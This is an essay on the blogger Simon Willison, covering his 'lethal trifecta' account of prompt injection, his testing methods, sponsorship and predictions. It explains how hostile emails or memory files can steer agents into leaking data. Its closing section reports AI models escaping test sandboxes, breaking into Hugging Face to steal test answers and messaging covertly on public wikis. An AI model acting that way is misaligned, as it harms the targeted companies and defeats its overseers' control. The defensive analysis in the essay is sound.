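Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, linked to the post on the day it appeared, with the comment "Might need a bit more polish". By 17 February, Twitter was reporting 30.4 million views of Musk's tweet. Willison (2023), in *Analytics*, counted 959,000 unique visitors to the post, 721,000 of them from Twitter. If nearly all of those came from Musk's link, about 2.4% of the views led to a visit. By 24 February the post had received more than a million unique visitors. Willison put the traffic figures into Datasette so that readers could explore them.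 His site stayed up because Cloudflare was serving stored copies of its pages. Fischer (2023), in *What Happens When Elon Musk Tweets A Link To Your Service*, describes how the surge affected the company that supplied the site's advertisements.

It also led to Willison's first live television interview, on NewsNation on 18 February. The presenter, Natasha Zouves, had been on the Stanford fellowship with him. He published a transcript in *I talked about Bing and tried to explain language models* (Willison, 2023). Zouves introduced him as the person Bing had threatened, and he explained that the person was von Hagen.

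Willison told viewers that the technology could only complete sentences. It can follow "the first man on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". A model trained on Wikipedia and much of the internet does this well enough to feel like a real person. The programme then showed part of a New York Times journalist's conversation with Bing, in which the chatbot had declared its love for him in a string of very similar sentences. Willison used this as an example of sentence completion, since an obvious continuation of "you're married, but you're not happy" is "you're married, but you're not satisfied". His explanation was good for a five-minute interview, though it left out the human feedback he had discussed in his post, which also affects how a chatbot replies.

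Zouves asked whether people should be worried. Willison said Bing could not blackmail anyone or steal nuclear secrets. He was more concerned that it might reinforce someone's belief in a conspiracy theory or persuade a person to do something terrible.

By then Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges. Willison got access the following week and was surprised by how good Bing was, even with the new limits. He worried that he would miss some of its mistakes and remember them as facts. But he was also uncomfortable with the idea that the technology was too dangerous for the public when he was happy to use it himself.

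### The lethal trifecta

When Willison told viewers that Bing couldn't carry out its threats, the chatbot could do little more than search the web and write replies. Developers later connected language models to email, private files and other services, which made prompt injection much more dangerous.

By then Willison had largely given up on the fix he had suggested in 2022. On 13 April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying it was becoming clear that separating instructions from data would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing design of language models. A database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterized query can keep them apart. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. A developer can label part of the text as data, but the label is also text in that sequence. The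 model will probably treat that part as data, but it isn't guaranteed to.

In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, turned to what people could do while the flaw remained. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, puts its user's data at risk if it has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, such as web pages or messages from strangers
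- a way to send information out

An assistant that manages someone's email has all three. The inbox is private, anyone can send a message to it, and the assistant can send replies. A stranger could send a message containing instructions to forward private emails, and the assistant might follow them when it read the message.

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, and his Datasette Apps plugin stops applications from contacting outside websites. But it is easy to overlook a way of sending data out, because a program can include information in the address of a web page or image it requests.

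He listed 14 products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app, and three more from the previous few weeks. The companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route an attacker could use to send data out. But they couldn't protect users who combined tools themselves. Willison was particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, because it encouraged people to do that. He also distrusted products that advertised a 95% success rate at catching attacks, for the same reason he had given in 2022.

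Willison chose the name "lethal trifecta" with the confusion over his earlier term, "prompt injection", in mind. Many people assumed that prompt injection meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot to make it break its own rules, which Willison calls jailbreaking. Developers who confused the two often ignored prompt injection because they didn't think an embarrassing answer from a chatbot was their problem. The meaning of "lethal trifecta" isn't obvious from the name, so he hoped people would look it up.

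The Economist used the phrase in two articles in September 2025. Willison wrote about one of them in a blog post with the same title, *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025), and called the article the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. He had talked to its writer, Alex Hern, and worried that companies might not take the risk seriously until someone stole millions of dollars.

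He liked the other article less. The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* recommended that AI engineers learn from Victorian bridge builders, who made everything stronger than necessary because they could not trust their iron. Willison agreed that people who build on language models have to allow for unpredictable behaviour, but he did not think the bridge builders' approach was right for security, because if one attack in a hundred gets through, an attacker will look for that one. His objection seems right, since flaws in iron are not caused by someone trying to bring the bridge down. Extra layers of protection can still make attacks harder, but they cannot replace removing one of the trifecta's three parts.

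### Replies from security researchers

Willison's idea resembles an older rule for the Chromium web browser. The rule, part of Chromium's security guidelines since 2019, is that programmers should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges in the same code. Willison learned of it from another developer in August 2025.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, drew on both. It lets an AI agent do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and communicate externally or "change state", for instance by altering a record. An agent that needs to do all three should have human supervision. By including state changes, the rule covers a gap that Willison had acknowledged in his August talk. The lethal trifecta is about stealing data, but an attacker might also want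 an agent to delete files or make a payment. Meta cautioned that the rule was not enough on its own, since a user might approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre objected to the comparison with SQL injection behind Willison's earlier term, "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, called the comparison dangerous because it might lead security specialists to expect a similar fix. He recommended treating a language model as a deputy that strangers will always be able to confuse, and using ordinary software to limit what it can do. He added that an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

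Willison had reached much the same conclusion about the fix in April 2023. His analogy still describes the cause well, since developers create both problems by joining trusted and untrusted text. But it is misleading about the fix, and many people know the name without having read his later note. David C also agrees with Willison on practical advice, and recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing that the stranger could not.

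By 2026 researchers were applying the lethal trifecta to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with access to its user's own device. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey published in May, credits Willison with the term and finds all three parts in OpenClaw. It concludes that better-written prompts cannot fully solve the problem. *ASTELD* (2026), published in August, warns that an attacker could change the files OpenClaw uses as its memory, so that harmful instructions would remain after a restart. It attributes this risk to the software's design, which handles untrusted text and controls powerful tools with no barrier between them.

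Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta", but not everyone who uses it credits him. McKerchar does in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos. Krohn credits The Economist in *The "Lethal Trifecta"*, a podcast episode from October 2025, and *ASTELD* attributes the term to Microsoft.

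## How he works, who pays him and what he argues

Willison still publishes most of his work on his blog, which carries long entries, short posts about a link, quotations, notes and chapters of longer guides. Only nine of the 118 items he published in May 2026 were long entries. The rest were 20 links, 19 quotations, five notes, six newsletters and 59 "beats", which seem to be brief items about software releases and other work.

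Willison has a policy of not writing about anything he can't try himself. This left him with little to say about Google's 2026 developer conference, because many of the products were "coming soon". He also prefers publicly available products to early previews, since companies have sometimes released something different from what they previewed.

His free newsletter goes out about once a week and repeats what has appeared on the blog. A shorter one goes out at the end of each month to people who give him at least $10 a month through GitHub. In *About me*, Willison describes it as a ten-minute read and advertises it with the line "Pay me to send you less!" Everyone else can read it a month later.

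### The llm tool and the pelican test

Willison often tries out models with llm, a command-line program and Python library he wrote. It sends the user's prompt to the chosen model, prints the reply and logs both in a SQLite database. Like Datasette, it accepts plugins, which connect it to more companies' models. In November 2026 Willison wrote a plugin for GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and then found that Tommy Hughes had already made one for Z.ai's models. He released his own because Hughes's did not yet support GLM-5.4, and he expects to retire it once Hughes's does.

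A tool that deals with several companies must not send one company's key to another. A key is a secret code that identifies a customer and lets the company charge them. On 11 November Willison (2026) fixed two faults that Daniel de Araujo had reported, which could have sent a user's OpenAI key to another company.

For a couple of years he has given new models the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG drawing consists of code, so a model that produces only text can still draw one. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, called this "probably the world's stupidest benchmark". The task is still hard because pelicans and bicycles are both difficult to draw and pelicans can't ride bicycles, and anyone can see at a glance whether the result looks right.

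The test is useful for comparing versions and settings of related models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for about 4 cents at its "high" reasoning level. One level up, it produced six times as much text, cost about 24 cents and drew a pelican that Willison thought competitive with the one from Gemini 4 Neon, a more expensive model. Families of models also have recognisable styles, and he has used pelicans to guess who made a model that a company was testing anonymously. Claire Vo, who runs ChatPRD, a service for product managers, found pelican prompts among the requests from people abusing her free trial. Willison presumes they wanted to know which model they were getting.

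How well a model draws a pelican on a bicycle is poor evidence of its other abilities. Willison credits Claude Opus 4.5 with making coding agents reliable, but it drew something like a duck on a misshapen bicycle. (A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and correct code in a loop.) Willison (2026) reported in a newsletter headline that a model running on his laptop had drawn a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. He also tends to show only one drawing for each setting, so luck affects the results.

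AI companies know about the test too, and could train their models for it. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November, its chief executive promoted a game, built by the model, in which the player is a pelican on a bicycle. By then Willison was also using a second test, because Gemini's pelicans had been good for so long. He asks models to animate the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did worse at this than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, although he had liked its pelican.

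### Comparing Claude's instructions

His post of 2 September 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), is a more careful piece of testing. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. Anthropic publishes the current and old system prompts for its Claude apps. Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. He stored them on GitHub, which marks every line that differs.

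The change that most interested him was a long new section on copyright. It told Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even if a user pasted in the lines one at a time and claimed to have written them. Songs and poems first published before 1929 were exempt. News had broken days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

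The new section also forbade Claude to draw well-known characters. Its example was a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the model answer, Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Claude offered him the axolotl in almost the same words.

The old prompt had allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The new prompt left this out and told Claude to stay helpful without becoming submissive. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending conversations, and the model described two situations in which it would use the tool. It may have had other instructions or learned about the tool in training. It may also have made up the answer, since models often describe themselves wrongly.

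Anyone can repeat the comparison, so it is strong evidence of what Anthropic changed, though weaker evidence of why. The lawsuit is a plausible reason for the rule about lyrics, but Willison's only evidence for it was the timing. His hedgehog test shows that the model could follow an example in its own instructions. He would have had to try characters the prompt did not describe to find out how well the rule worked in general.

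### Readers

The clearest figures on Willison's popularity come from Hacker News, a forum where people in the technology industry post links and vote on them. Michael Lynch, who runs the website Refactoring English, ranks personal blogs by how well they do there. Willison came first in 2023, 2024 and 2025. He ranks third of all time, behind Paul Graham, who created Hacker News, and the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs.

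Lynch adds up the votes for each blog's posts over the year. Refactoring English's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025* counts people who blog as individuals, so it leaves out posts on company and team blogs. Lynch identifies personal blogs with a list that he keeps by hand, which has gaps, particularly for early years. In *The most popular blogs of Hacker News in 2025* (Willison, 2026), Willison found that he ranked 85th for 2007 but expected that many blogs from that year were missing. He was 30th in 2021 and third in 2022, the year he began publishing his experiments with GPT-3.

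Ranking people by their total votes on Hacker News favours those who post a lot. Willison published more than 1,000 posts in 2025, only 118 of them full-length articles, and some of the most popular were short quotations or links with a little commentary. Mahad Kalam wrote the year's most popular post, but came 21st because it was his only one. The ranking also leaves out newsletter subscribers and blog readers who don't vote on Hacker News.

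Willison has also influenced the words people use to discuss AI. Besides his two security terms, he helped spread "slop" as a name for unwanted AI-generated content with a post in May 2024, though others were already using the word.

Lynch thinks Willison stands out among AI bloggers because he tries every tool he can and has no allegiance to any company. Lynch also wrote that Willison "isn't selling you anything" at the start of January 2026, a month before Willison began selling sponsorship.

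### Who pays him

Since February 2026, Willison has sold weekly sponsorships, which put a text banner on his blog and a message at the top of his free newsletter. Recent sponsors include Greptile, which sells AI code review, and WorkOS, which advertised a way for AI agents to sign up for online services. He also earns money from GitHub sponsors, consulting, training, other advertisements and Twitter's revenue-sharing programme. The hosting company Fly.io sponsors part of his work on Datasette Cloud. He works one day a week for Prime Radiant, Jesse Vincent's applied AI research lab, and sits on the board of the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python language.

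He has no full-time employer and decides for himself what to publish, but he has close contact with the companies he covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral frequently invite him to try products before release, often on condition that he says nothing about them until an agreed date. They also often give him free credits and invite him to events. He says he has accepted payment from a company that makes language models only once, when OpenAI paid for his time at a GPT-5 preview that it used in a video.

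This access could influence his coverage. A writer who depends on invitations has a reason not to offend the companies that send them, and someone with free credits may care less about a product's price than paying customers do. His banner sponsors also have an interest in programmers adopting AI.

Willison's main safeguard is publishing a list of these arrangements. He says he takes no payment for writing about particular topics, gives sponsors no influence over what he writes, and will mention any conflict with his consulting in the relevant post. OpenAI asked for no control over what he wrote after the preview, except the publication date. When he wrote about software he had made with Prime Radiant, he named the lab in the post.

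Disclosure helps readers judge his work, but they still can't tell what he would have written without the access companies give him. He does criticise those companies. In 2026 he called Google's prices confusing, and pointed out that the company had known for weeks about break-ins by its model before a newspaper asked about them. Readers would find it harder to spot a subtler bias, such as spending more time on products he gets free.

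Journalists often call Willison an AI researcher, but he describes himself as a developer in his biography. His research is mainly building things and trying them out. He uses "research task" to mean an experiment he gives to a coding agent. In one, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a SQLite extension, mainly to see how it would divide the work among a network of smaller agents.

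His project with Prime Radiant, released in November 2026, was about sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running code that might do damage. The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends its code there to run. The user chooses which websites the code can contact, and the sandbox can add passwords to requests so that the agent never sees them. If a prompt injection attack succeeded, the agent would have less data to leak and fewer places to send it.

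### Three inflection points

Willison's main subject in 2026 has been the rapid improvement of coding agents. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), his write-up of a November keynote, identifies three "inflection points", his term for moments when a small improvement in a model makes something work that had not really worked before.

He dates the first to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Before then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, it solved most of his everyday problems correctly. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Willison on this change. Its author had stopped writing code by hand at about the same time, after almost four decades.

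The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison now calls a model "Fable class" if it can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and the right tools. In November, he couldn't find something that was beeping in a room full of boxes, so he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones, and located the beep to within about 40 centimetres.

In a September talk, Willison said his first attempts at making computer games with AI had been dull, and he offered this as reassurance that people still had a role. He then told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game "a LOT more fun", and the model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it. He found the result deeply entertaining, and by October he had to take back what he had told the audience.

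He hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth. In three weeks with it, he released three new versions of Datasette and five of the llm tool, and he says it can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe. Willison also looked for the effect of coding agents in Datasette's GitHub history. The busiest week, in 2026, added 37,022 lines of code, more than twice as many as any other spike. Line counts measure the increase in his output but not any improvement in the software.

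O'Shei (2026), in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, objected that the story of three inflection points is too neat. In his view, an improvement is an inflection point only if it changes how programmers design systems or what the systems cost to run. Developers who treat every new model as a turning point risk constantly rewriting their software. O'Shei would rather ask "which failures quietly stopped happening".

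Willison does not appear to have replied. His first inflection point passes O'Shei's test fairly well because it marked a change in how often he had to correct the agent. The third is harder to defend by that test because it rests on whether he and some people he met at conferences enjoyed their games. Willison is describing what one expert can now do, which is useful but doesn't tell a company when to redesign its systems.

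### Predictions

Willison has also made predictions that he can check later. In January 2026 he appeared on the technology podcast Oxide and Friends, although he wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that he had done "very badly" the previous year (Willison, 2026). He set out his new forecasts in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026).

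Willison predicted that within a year nobody would be able to deny that language models write good code. Models are easy to train on code because programmers can check automatically whether it works. By September he thought this prediction had come true. He had also predicted that programmers would solve sandboxing, but could report only that about 40 of the 277 sessions at a conference had touched on sandboxing or agent security. Those sessions are evidence that people were working on the problem, but the year's incidents showed that even AI companies' own sandboxes could fail.

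His third forecast was a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, named after the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. He took the comparison from Johann Rehberger, who argues that people grow used to unsafe practices when nothing goes wrong at first. Willison feared a prompt injection attack that would spread from one programmer's computer to another. This had not happened by September, and he admits that he makes a similar prediction every six months.

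Willison may now be less worried about prompt injection. *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026), which introduces a podcast interview with him, lists "Why Simon now thinks prompt injection may be solved" among the topics. This would be a large change from his earlier view that it might be impossible to fix. Willison's post about the interview doesn't repeat the claim, and the day after the recording he still recommended sandboxes as protection against such attacks.

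Willison predicted that within three years someone would build a web browser mainly with AI. Later that month, a programmer using a single coding agent built a basic one in three days. Willison then raised his forecast, predicting that by 2029 a small team would build a browser good enough for everyday use.

He also expected it to be clear within three years how cheap code would affect programmers' careers. Cheap code could make their skills less valuable, or people could want so much more software that programmers earned more. He thought that within six years nobody would be paid just to type code, but he still expected software engineering to be an enormous career. In November he told Rachitsky that engineers would have to decide what was worth building and make it fast and secure. He had trouble imagining someone without technical knowledge making software good enough for other people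 to use.

### Escaped agents and AI takeover

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Willison called it "science fiction that happened". Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British government's AI Security Institute later confirmed incidents of their own. Willison gave the subject a tag on his blog.

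Willison concluded that the best models, without their usual restrictions, will find a weakness if there is one, and that the whole software industry needs better security. He also blamed the people running the tests. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

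In August he suggested that the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI was still training the model, and was rewarding it for completing hacking tasks but had not yet taught it when to hold back. Willison said he knew little about how such training works in practice and asked people who knew more to correct him.

He also published a different view by Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist. Ptacek believed that a freely available model from 2025, with the right software around it, could have escaped in the same way and hacked most networks. He said people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Some of the other incidents support Ptacek, since the models got in with weak passwords or publicly exposed login details. But the model in the Hugging Face case found a previously unknown flaw in the software confining it, which better supports Willison's emphasis on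 what the newest models can do.

Willison has said much less about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but he follows recursive self-improvement, which he defines as AI systems helping to train their successors. When OpenAI published two pieces about it on one day, he joked that it was the company's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, the industry's older name for its goal.

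He gave his clearest statement on AI takeover in the November interview with Rachitsky. He said he was "not so scared" of it, because people are very good at adapting. If AI became frightening, he said, he trusted people in the AI companies and in wider society to respond. He also argued that AI agents lack agency, which he thinks is uniquely human and involves deciding what to change about the world and why. He called this a very optimistic view.

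The incidents he has covered partly support his confidence. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases of its own, and OpenAI introduced monitoring that lets staff stop a training run. But the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted five days. In another case, OpenAI's agents exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks, and outside researchers revealed it. The agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI had set, so an agent may not need agency in Willison's sense to cause trouble before anyone responds.
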